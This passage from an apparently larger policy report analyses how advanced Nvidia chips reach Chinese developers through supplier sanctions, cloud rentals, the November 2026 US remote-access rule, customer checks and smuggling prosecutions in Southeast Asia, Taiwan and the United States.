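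Anyone who breaks Nvidia's driver licence loses it automatically, without notice, and must stop using the driver and destroy every copy. But the driver keeps running after the licence ends, and a smuggler is unlikely to delete it. A large cloud company would take the loss more seriously, because it has assets that Nvidia could pursue and customers who expect it to operate legally.

### What a supplier can withhold

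A supplier doesn't need a court's permission to stop providing things it has never promised. These are the main possibilities:

| What the supplier withholds | Who loses most | Does a second-hand or smuggled chip still work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future supply | Buyers that need more chips or the next generation | Yes |
| Warranty | Owners of machines that break | Yes, until it breaks |
| Technical support | Owners without their own experts | Yes |
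| Software updates | Users who need new features or security fixes | Yes, with the old software |
| Partner status | Resellers and cloud companies that rely on it for supply, prices or reputation | Yes |

The last column hardly varies because an accelerator does not ordinarily have to contact its supplier to run. Withholding these things makes a chip less reliable or less useful over time, but does not switch it off. The loan against the Shanghai rack suggests that diverted machines keep much of their value even when their owners can't expect help from Nvidia.

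Future supply matters most to a developer that wants to stay at the frontier. Newer chips can do the same training run with fewer machines, so a developer limited to its old chips would soon need far more hardware and electricity than its rivals. A front company set up for a single purchase need not worry about being cut off, because its owners can register another company under a new name before the next order.

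A second-hand or smuggled chip may have no valid warranty, so its owner would lose little if the supplier refused warranty service. If 5% of chips failed each year, the owner of a 72-chip rack would lose three or four annually and could buy replacements on the second-hand market. Support matters more to a hospital or university that bought its first few servers than to a large AI company with its own engineers. A supplier can pressure resellers by threatening to withdraw their partner status, but withdrawing it doesn't affect a customer that already has its chips.

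Nvidia would have trouble withholding driver updates from one owner while supplying the rest, even though it has no obligation to provide updates unless it has separately agreed to do so. It offers many drivers for public download, and its licence lets anyone redistribute unmodified drivers for Linux, the operating system that most AI servers use. Withholding updates might otherwise be a stronger sanction, because every user needs software. If Nvidia did succeed, the machines would go without security fixes. That could work against the purpose of a safety condition, because hackers could more easily steal whatever model the machines were running.

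Nvidia has promised more to customers that buy software subscriptions, which normally include support and updates. But its terms let a customer with a perpetual licence keep using the last supported version after support ends.

### The November 2026 shipment stop

In the strongest recent example of a supplier withholding supply, Nvidia told server makers to stop supplying Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reports that this came about a week after the United States began requiring export licences for advanced chips going to several Southeast Asian countries. The Financial Times' sources did not know whether the stop was temporary.

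A supplier can have a lot of power over companies with which it has no contract. Buyers in Malaysia had ordered from Dell and Super Micro, which can't easily defy Nvidia because they need its chips for future servers. Nvidia also didn't have to investigate each buyer, because it needed only the destination country, which server makers already know.

The halt in server deliveries also disrupted a plan by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, to rent computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to two of the people cited by TechSpot, some of the project's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million in credit because of the disruption, and ByteDance might abandon the deal. A neocloud that borrows to buy chips can therefore lose credit when its supply is threatened, even before it runs short of chips. The halt did not affect servers that buyers had already installed.

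Nvidia stopped these shipments in response to a law. Its sources gave no sign that it would have stopped them otherwise, and shipping without a required licence would have exposed Nvidia and its server makers to prosecution. The stop is therefore poor evidence of what a supplier would choose to do for safety, as is the 51% rule for cloud companies.

A supplier that withheld chips without a government order would also be in a weaker legal position. A company can often defend a late or cancelled delivery on the grounds that the law forbade it, but not on the grounds of a safety policy it adopted after taking the order. The supplier would need to reserve the right to refuse delivery in its contracts with server makers, and the server makers would need the same right in their contracts with buyers. The supplier would probably also have to be more selective than Nvidia was in November. Stopping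 all shipments to four countries would cut off every lawful buyer there because of the conduct of a few, and the supplier would have to justify that to its customers and shareholders.

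## How cloud rental hides the user

A company that rents chips through a cloud provider never takes delivery of them, so its name does not have to appear on a purchase order or customs declaration. A chip supplier could trace every serial number to the correct data hall in Johor, Malaysia, and still have no record of who is using the chips.

### From the landlord to the tenant's customers

Suppose the Dubai firm in the Johor example is a reseller. It rents 40 servers from the neocloud and passes them on to a software company in Singapore, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen. Many rentals are simpler than this, but every layer here is common. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognises in its guidance for data centres that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the servers, run the servers' cyber security and use the computing power.

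The landlord leases space to the neocloud and knows roughly how many racks are in the hall, how much electricity they use and whose staff enter. It has no dealings with the people who log in, and no business reason to ask about them.

The neocloud has a contract with the Dubai firm. It knows the firm's registered name, who pays the bills, which servers the firm rents, and when each rental began. It can also see the internet addresses people connect from, but these are weak evidence of location because anyone can route a connection through another country.

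The Dubai firm knows the Singapore company's name but has a reason not to tell the neocloud, which could then offer the Singapore company the same servers directly. Reselling is a normal business. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes a fast-growing group of start-ups that lease capacity from cloud companies and resell it. Some are now buying chips because they can't lease enough.

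The Singapore company knows who owns it and what it is running. It may have customers of its own, such as businesses that pay to use its chatbot. It may be a real business with a Chinese owner, or the group in Shenzhen may have set it up only to sign the contract and may supply all the engineers, data and money. The neocloud's records would look the same in either case.

The chip supplier would learn about the group in Shenzhen only if the Singapore company told the Dubai firm, the Dubai firm told the neocloud, and the neocloud told the supplier.

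### What a cloud company sees of its tenants' work

How much a cloud company can see also depends on what it rents out. In a bare-metal rental, the tenant gets whole servers and installs its own software. In a managed service, the cloud company runs the software and the tenant sends it work. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary.

| What the tenant rents | What the tenant controls | What the cloud company ordinarily sees |
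| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare-metal servers | Everything on the machine, including the operating system | Electricity use, hardware faults, volume of network traffic |
| Virtual machines | The operating system inside its share of a server | The same, plus how much of each server the tenant has |
| A managed training service | The data and settings for each job | How many chips each job uses and for how long, and often the software and data |
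| Access to a finished model | The requests it sends | Which model it uses, and usually the requests and answers |

Developers of large models tend to prefer bare metal because they want full speed and don't want another company's software near a valuable model. As a result, the cloud company sees the least detail about the workloads that a condition on large training runs would cover. It could still tell that a tenant had run 4,000 chips at full load for three months, which would suggest a large training run, but inferring what the chips were computing is a separate technical problem.

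A managed service gives its operator a much better view of what customers do, but the operator may itself be renting the servers. If a start-up that resells capacity runs a managed service on a neocloud's bare-metal servers, the neocloud sees only the start-up as its customer, not the thousands of customers and their jobs that the start-up sees.

### Why renting was legal for years

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology that move to another country or another holder. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside those rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The chip stays in its rack and the tenant receives only the results of the calculations. Similarly, BIS did not count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as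 an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Cloud rental mattered much more once the United States began to restrict AI chips in 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then required sellers, from November 17, 2023, to have a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that was headquartered in China or another listed country, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever the buyer itself was located. A Chinese group could no longer buy these chips without a licence for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips in another company's data centre there. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, said in China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) that "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it."

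In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller could need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. At the same time it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. That rule would have treated rentals to Chinese companies as indirect violations of the export ban, according to 3DTested's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*.

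A year later, BIS was still not restricting existing rentals. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it confirmed the headquarters test for purchases but added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using the chips they had.

### Chinese companies' rentals abroad

Chinese companies took advantage of the gap early. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that the United States had blacklisted in 2019, could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips, so it rented them, employees told the Financial Times. ForkLog's *Media*, which retells the report, adds that the employees found renting expensive but workable. The American companies Google and Microsoft offered Chinese customers Nvidia servers in data centres outside China, as Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help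 Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips*. ByteDance rented Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Chinese companies exploiting sanctions loophole by accessing GPUs in the US*.

Southeast Asia later became a centre of this business. Alibaba and ByteDance were leasing chips from foreign-owned data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techwormom's *Chinese tech giants move AI training overseas to access Nvidia chips*. A data-centre operator in Singapore called hosting Chinese AI work "an obvious choice".

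The Wall Street Journal reported the most detailed Malaysian case. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) recounts that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. According to the Journal, their company rented about 300 servers. The Journal also reported that the company first signed through a Singapore subsidiary, then registered a Malaysian company with local directors and an offshore parent after the data centre asked it to use a local entity. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, and that data centres there "are free to make their own commercial decisions".

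The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, an American server maker, had sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat rented them to INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai. The sale and the rental appear to have been legal. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, so a supplier that checked only its own customer's name would have seen an American company.

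Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has been linked to chip rentals in several places. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in summer 2026 that Moonshot had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network. By November it was reportedly looking for capacity in Europe as well (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Bloomberg also found documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China, where Nvidia may not sell them. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). If the documents are genuine, Moonshot could use banned chips without importing or owning any.

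Many of these accounts rely on unnamed people or leaked documents, and some could be wrong in detail. The general pattern is hard to doubt, because several news organisations found it independently and the companies had little legal reason to hide it. But the US government did not know its full extent. In August 2026, BIS's enforcement arm was still compiling a list of the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which cites Bloomberg.

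### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS published a rule against these rentals on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Chinese AI companies had expected the rule and were already rushing to reserve Nvidia capacity, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

The rule does not ban renting itself, but a company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from the listed countries (Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China). "Knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability, so a server maker that ignores obvious signs of a Chinese tenant can still break the rule.

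The number of chips needed to reach the limit depends on the chip model. US rules count a chip's best result at any bit length, so newer chips that are very fast on 4-bit numbers score higher. The figures below come from Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 330 |
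| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000, depending on the server | about 200 to 220 |

Three racks of 72 B300-class chips each would exceed the limit. The racks in Indonesia had about seven times the computing power it allows. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, they had about three times the limit.

The limit is still low compared with frontier training. At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 760 chips would complete about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. A developer would need 42 rentals of that size to complete a run of 10^26 operations in the same time.

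**Linked data centres.** The rule counts the computing power of data centres together if they share resources, balance work and copy data between them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing a tenant's chips between two buildings therefore doesn't by itself keep an operator under the limit. A neocloud that provides Chinese customers with 7,000,000 TPP from Johor and the same amount from Jakarta is over the limit if the two sites work as one system, but under it if they are separate. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing power they provide to listed-country customers.

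The ultimate-parent test already applied to buyers and now applies to tenants too, so the Singapore company in the invented example would count as Chinese. The test depends on where the parent has its headquarters, even if it is registered elsewhere. Many Chinese technology groups, for example, have a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

Suppose a neocloud buys chips for Japanese tenants and rents them to a Chinese company a year later. If the new rental takes the neocloud over the limit, the change of use can itself require a licence, even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. A supplier's sales contract can't ordinarily bind a later owner this way. But BIS still has to find out that the tenants have changed.

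Under the 90-day clause, data centres that were already over the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so BIS is threatening them with the loss of future chips, as a supplier could.

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the tenants are. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This part of the rule led Nvidia to stop shipments.

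The rule concerns data centres overseas, so it does not appear to cover a rental on American soil like ByteDance's from Oracle. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. ByteDance could rent chips to recommend TikTok videos and use the same chips to train a language model at night. To rely on the exemption safely, a cloud company would need to know what its tenant was running, which it ordinarily doesn't in a bare-metal rental.

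### How a cloud company checks a customer

In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. BIS does not prescribe a single procedure in that summary, but a careful know-your-customer check usually runs as follows:

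1. The customer gives its registered name, address, directors and payment details, and the cloud company compares them with a company register and identity documents.
2. The cloud company searches for those names on sanctions and export blacklists.
3. It traces the owners upwards until it reaches a person or a company that nobody else controls, and finds out where that company has its headquarters.
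4. It asks how many chips the customer needs, what for, and whether anyone else will use them.
5. It considers whether the answers make sense. A two-person company that wants 1,000 chips and pays from an unrelated account should have to explain itself.
6. It repeats the check when the customer renews, rents much more, changes owner or starts logging in from somewhere unexpected.

A shell company can pass the first two steps with genuine papers. The Malaysian company in the Journal's report had a real registration and real local directors, so checking a register would have confirmed everything on the form. The cloud company is more likely to notice a problem at the fifth step, which requires judgement. But a salesperson who wants the deal may not look very hard, since a tenant with 760 H100s pays about $13 million a year at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

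Subsidiaries complicate the third step. If the owners include a holding company in a place where the company register is closed to the public, the cloud company has to rely on the customer's own ownership chart. One false link in that chart is enough to hide a parent company in Shenzhen. Even an accurate chart can be hard to interpret. A Chinese investor's 30% stake should come up in the check, but it would not by itself put the company's headquarters in China.

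When a neocloud's customer is a reseller, the neocloud can correctly identify the reseller and still learn nothing about the user. It could demand the names of the reseller's customers, or forbid reselling, but it would then have to check whether the reseller was telling the truth. Small customers of a managed service may also come and go within hours, too quickly for anyone to trace who owns them.

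A developer can also hide the size of its computing project without lying, by splitting the rental among providers. It could rent 700 H100s under its own name from each of ten unconnected cloud companies, and each company would correctly conclude that it was below the limit. If the developer then used all 7,000 chips for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but no provider would know about the others. Slow connections between distant sites make such a run harder, though they matter less for work that divides easily, such as answering users' questions. Someone would have to compare the companies' records to notice the split, and no known system does that.

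In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS created a scheme to check data centres in advance and approve them as trusted recipients of chips. An approved operator still has to keep track of its own tenants.

The US government has also tried to make identity checks compulsory. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services verify the identity of all foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Industry groups objected to the cost and the loss of privacy, and warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States.

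Commerce does not appear to have finalised the 2024 proposal. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind its AI reporting requirement, but he left in place the order behind its identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021. The November 2026 rule covers some of the same activity through a different mechanism. It applies to foreign cloud companies, which the proposal mostly did not, but it covers only large rentals to companies from certain countries.

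Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) summarises in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is right, Nvidia can see much more about end use than before, because it learns tenants' names while it can still refuse the order. The list would become less useful as tenants change, and it would name a reseller but not the reseller's customers unless Nvidia asked for those too.

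A supplier could also use such a list to enforce a safety condition. To enforce a ban on renting to unnamed users, it would need tenants' names but would not need to know where each tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A supplier could also adapt the capacity limit to cover large training runs, by requiring safety tests from any developer that rents more than, say, 10,000 chips. The cloud company could apply that limit without looking at the tenant's work, but the limit would also apply to some tenants who were not training anything and would miss developers who split their rentals.

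### Objections to the rule and the case for it

Cloud companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so their full objections are not yet public. The law firm Morrison Foerster has already suggested that companies challenge the 12,000,000 TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites. It also says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal. These assertions worry operators who have relied on BIS's advice since 2009, because they could face penalties for deals they thought were lawful.

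The way the government wrote the rule has also attracted criticism. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Within days, owners put thousands of B300 chips up for sale, many of them originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers, and Asian data centres began looking for American tenants. Stan reports that B300 rental prices had fallen by about 7% in a month by late November. The fall is consistent with a sudden loss of large customers, though some of it may have other causes. The sellers' ban on Chinese tenants went further than the law, probably because it is cheaper to turn away every Chinese company than to measure how much computing power each one uses. Small tenants well under the limit can therefore lose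 access too.

The government argues that a rented chip is as useful as one in China. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wants to align the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has also defended the rule as a way to close off indirect access. Past rentals support the government's argument. iFlytek's employees described renting as a workable substitute for buying, and the engineers in Malaysia planned to return home with finished models.

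A reasonable argument for allowing rentals is that the owner of a rented chip can cut off the tenant's access, which nobody outside China can easily do with a smuggled chip. A cloud company also has some records of its customer. But cutting off access does not undo training, and a developer that has already copied its model can run it elsewhere.

Closing the rental route could also make smuggling more profitable. The black-market price of a B300 rack had climbed to $2.8 million by November 9, a week before BIS published the rule, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). If Chinese developers can no longer rent legally, some will pay more for smuggled chips, and others will rent through better-disguised companies. Either way, suppliers and governments would have less information than when those developers rented under their own names.

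## How chips have been smuggled through Southeast Asia

Smugglers use false papers, so most public knowledge about them comes from prosecutors, customs officers and researchers who study trade records. They have described Nvidia chips reaching China through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam since 2023.

Until the November 2026 rule, exporters could generally send advanced chips to most Southeast Asian countries without a US licence, so no US official had to review the order first. The region also has a large data-centre industry, so an order for hundreds of servers looks ordinary. Most of the smuggling accusations have not yet been tested in court.

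### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors don't say how much of that total reached China, but they say at least $510 million worth did during a few weeks in April and May 2025.

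Many of the servers went from American factories to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia, which had a logistics company repack them for China. Super Micro had to approve the sales internally, so the defendants and the buyer allegedly prepared false documents that named the buyer as the end user. Because the buyer was a real company that placed the orders and took delivery, the purchase orders, invoices and delivery notes would have matched. The deception was only about where the servers would go after delivery. A compliance officer with doubts might well have asked the sales side about the customer, but Liaw, one of the defendants, was the senior vice president for business development.

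Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. The defendants had allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to store its purchases. Sun and another broker later prepared some of these replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection, and surveillance cameras recorded them moving serial-number labels onto the replicas. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to the inspecting officer.

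The auditors did more than check paperwork, but they relied on the buyer to show them the right machines, and a label identifies a server only if nobody has moved the label. The Justice Department does not say whether Super Micro's auditors noticed anything wrong or what first exposed the scheme.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026, and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Super Micro's board, while Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In August the company denied that any of its present top managers had known about the scheme.

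In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees, over the alleged illegal export of servers with B300 chips to China. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan.

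Some of the defendants allegedly set up fake websites and falsified information to get around the export rules. Prosecutors say that company staff had to visit any customer that bought more than eight such servers, and that the Nvidia manager was responsible for authorising the chips' release. If the charges are right, the site-visit rule did not help because someone who could release the chips was part of the scheme. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for the manager and three others. Nvidia says it will work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

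### Front buyers in the United States

Other smugglers bought chips inside the United States, where sellers have no export paperwork to complete if they don't know the buyer plans to export the chips. In October 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

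In a related complaint, prosecutors allege that straw buyers told sellers the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. They say workers in American warehouses then relabelled the chips with an invented brand name, and that the export papers described them as generic computer parts. The sellers and customs officers would each have seen plausible papers, but neither had the other's to compare.

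The chips went to China, Hong Kong and other places, and the Justice Department names no stop in Southeast Asia. US authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing planned for February 2026. Prosecutors have charged two other men, one of whom ran the American subsidiary of a large Chinese technology company.

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small California computer company called EarthMade, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false documents that named permitted end users (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026).

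EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months, according to the indictment. Shipping companies don't usually pay for the goods they carry, so these payments were a much stronger warning than anything in the end-user documents. But a server maker selling to EarthMade would have seen only EarthMade's own payments.

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with buying chips through Janford Realtor, a company that had never handled any real estate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a scheme that used Malaysia and Thailand as transit countries and got 400 A100 chips into China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of 50 H200 chips and one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise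 supercomputers. The department does not give the chips' value, but says the group received over $3.89 million from China.

Janford, an estate agent, was an odd customer for AI chips, and a routine check of the buyer should have raised questions. But the owner of the electronics company that supplied Janford is one of the accused. That company was an ordinary reseller on paper, so Nvidia and its distributors would have had to look past it to find Janford.

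### Singapore's fraud charges

Police in Singapore allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of Aperia, a local technology group, lied to Dell, Super Micro and Asus by saying that one of Aperia's own companies would be the end user of the servers it was buying (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The controller of another company, Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly told Super Micro that the company would hold its servers and lease them to other companies. Neither claim would have surprised a server maker, since neoclouds buy servers to rent out.

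Singapore first charged three men in February 2025, and by July 2026 four people and four companies faced charges. The police had also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (US$43 million).

In November 2026 prosecutors turned to Aperia's alleged customers. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that they brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two Singapore firms, over 917 servers. The two firms obtained the servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

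News organisations describe the charges differently. AsiaOne mentions consent to fraud, while CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) mentions consent to money laundering by the two firms. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports at least one charge of acquiring the benefits of crime. These accounts may be consistent, because buying goods that the seller obtained by fraud can be a money-laundering offence.

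None of these accounts includes a price for the 917 servers. In one of the Lui transactions, 27 restricted servers cost about $7.6 million, or $280,000 each. At that price, the 917 would be worth roughly $260 million. If Aperia did resell them, the server makers' records would still have named Aperia as the end user, so they would have been wrong before any server left Singapore.

Singapore has its own export controls on strategic goods, but its government says it is not legally required to enforce another country's unilateral restrictions. According to Gao and Hawkins, the law minister told reporters that the case was an independent fraud investigation that began with an anonymous tip and was not directly tied to US export controls.

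Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison in Singapore, but the charge requires a lie. If a server maker never asks who will use its servers, a buyer can resell them without saying anything false. Singapore's police also have little power over what happens to servers in Malaysia or China, and need help from other governments to find out. In November 2026 the Singapore authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several companies (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

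The Singapore case is more relevant than the American ones to conditions that suppliers set for safety reasons, because the fraud charges concern what buyers told private companies and do not require a breach of US law. A supplier could require every buyer to state in writing who will use the chips and whether the buyer plans to resell them. A buyer in Singapore that lied to obtain the chips might then face the same charge, even if the supplier had asked only for safety reasons. The police would still have to learn of the lie and consider it worth pursuing.

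### Malaysia's seizures and its permit rule

On October 15, 2026, Malaysian customs officers inspected a shipment in the free-trade zone of the country's main airport and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million. The shipment's papers described them as electric components. The servers were being moved from one Asian country to another without the required permit, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs officials would not name either country.

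Customs officials believe that a syndicate used Malaysia as a transit point and attempted five smuggling operations, including one in June, when officers seized 72 servers at the same airport. A Malaysian firm that handled the October shipment is helping with the investigation, and the report mentions no charges. Customs has not said what the buyer told the server maker. The false description was meant for airport officials, and a server maker would not ordinarily see it.

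In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country on the way elsewhere. Customs officers who open a shipment can simply check for a permit, without having to prove that the chips were going to China. Malaysia can also punish anyone who ships without one, without enforcing American law.

Malaysia's permit rule covers only chips that leave or pass through the country. Malaysia requires no licence to import them and does not make data centres reveal their end users, as Teoh notes. A company in Johor can therefore sell a rack to another company in Johor without telling the government. Exports are also hard to trace. Sixteen months after the rule began, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia, following questions about the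 importer Megaspeed.

A chip supplier gains little from these permits unless Malaysia shares them. If it had them, it could compare the serial numbers on each permit with its sales records and find some exports it had not approved, but only those by exporters who had applied for a permit.

### Tracing shipments through trade records

Researchers can look for smuggling without a tip or a search warrant. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership information. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

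A trade record typically lists the exporter, the importer, and the value and a short description of the goods. These details are enough to link a chip's arrival in Malaysia to a later shipment to Hong Kong if the paperwork describes the chip accurately both times. But the Hong Kong company that receives the chip may not be its end user.

Chinese procurement records can fill part of that gap because they name the buyer. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, from companies without credentials. In these few cases, anyone reading the records could learn more about the end user than Nvidia could from its own sales files.

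C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. This method would have missed the Malaysian shipment of "electric components" and Hsu's "generic computer parts". It is therefore better at finding small or careless exporters than the large schemes that matter most for frontier training. The 50 shipments C4ADS found were worth an average of $268,000, about the price of one server. In a few weeks, the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted 38 times the total that C4ADS found in three years of trade data.

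### How many chips get through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Estimates vary widely because they rely on a limited number of reported deals and on assumptions about unreported ones. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

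The Super Micro case suggests that the low end of the range is too low, at least for 2025. Servers in the Lui case cost about $280,000 each, and those that Malaysia seized in October were worth about $410,000 each. At those prices, $510 million would buy between 1,200 and 1,800 servers. If each server held eight chips, this one alleged scheme would have sent 10,000 to 15,000 chips to China within weeks. That is roughly a third to a half of the 32,000 H100s needed for the 10^26-operation training run described earlier, although the chips may have gone to many users.

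Other figures cover different periods and activities:

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Center for a New American Security, 2025 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median 140,000 | Chips smuggled to China in 2024 |
| Financial Times, July 2025 | At least $1 billion | Nvidia chips smuggled to China in the three months after the US tightened its controls |
| Culper Research, May 2026 | More than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026 | Sales driven by China, through smuggling and Southeast Asian intermediaries |

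The Financial Times figure fits the think tank's range fairly well. At $30,000 to $60,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, an annual rate of roughly 70,000 to 130,000.

Culper's claim would mean tens of billions of dollars in a year, but it deserves much less weight as a measure of smuggling. Culper is a short-seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Its figure also includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, and some of those chips may have stayed in the region for Chinese companies to rent legally.

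By contrast, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged that claim in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) and asked what records supported it. The claim is untenable now that Hsu and Sun have pleaded guilty, regardless of what Nvidia knew when Huang made it.

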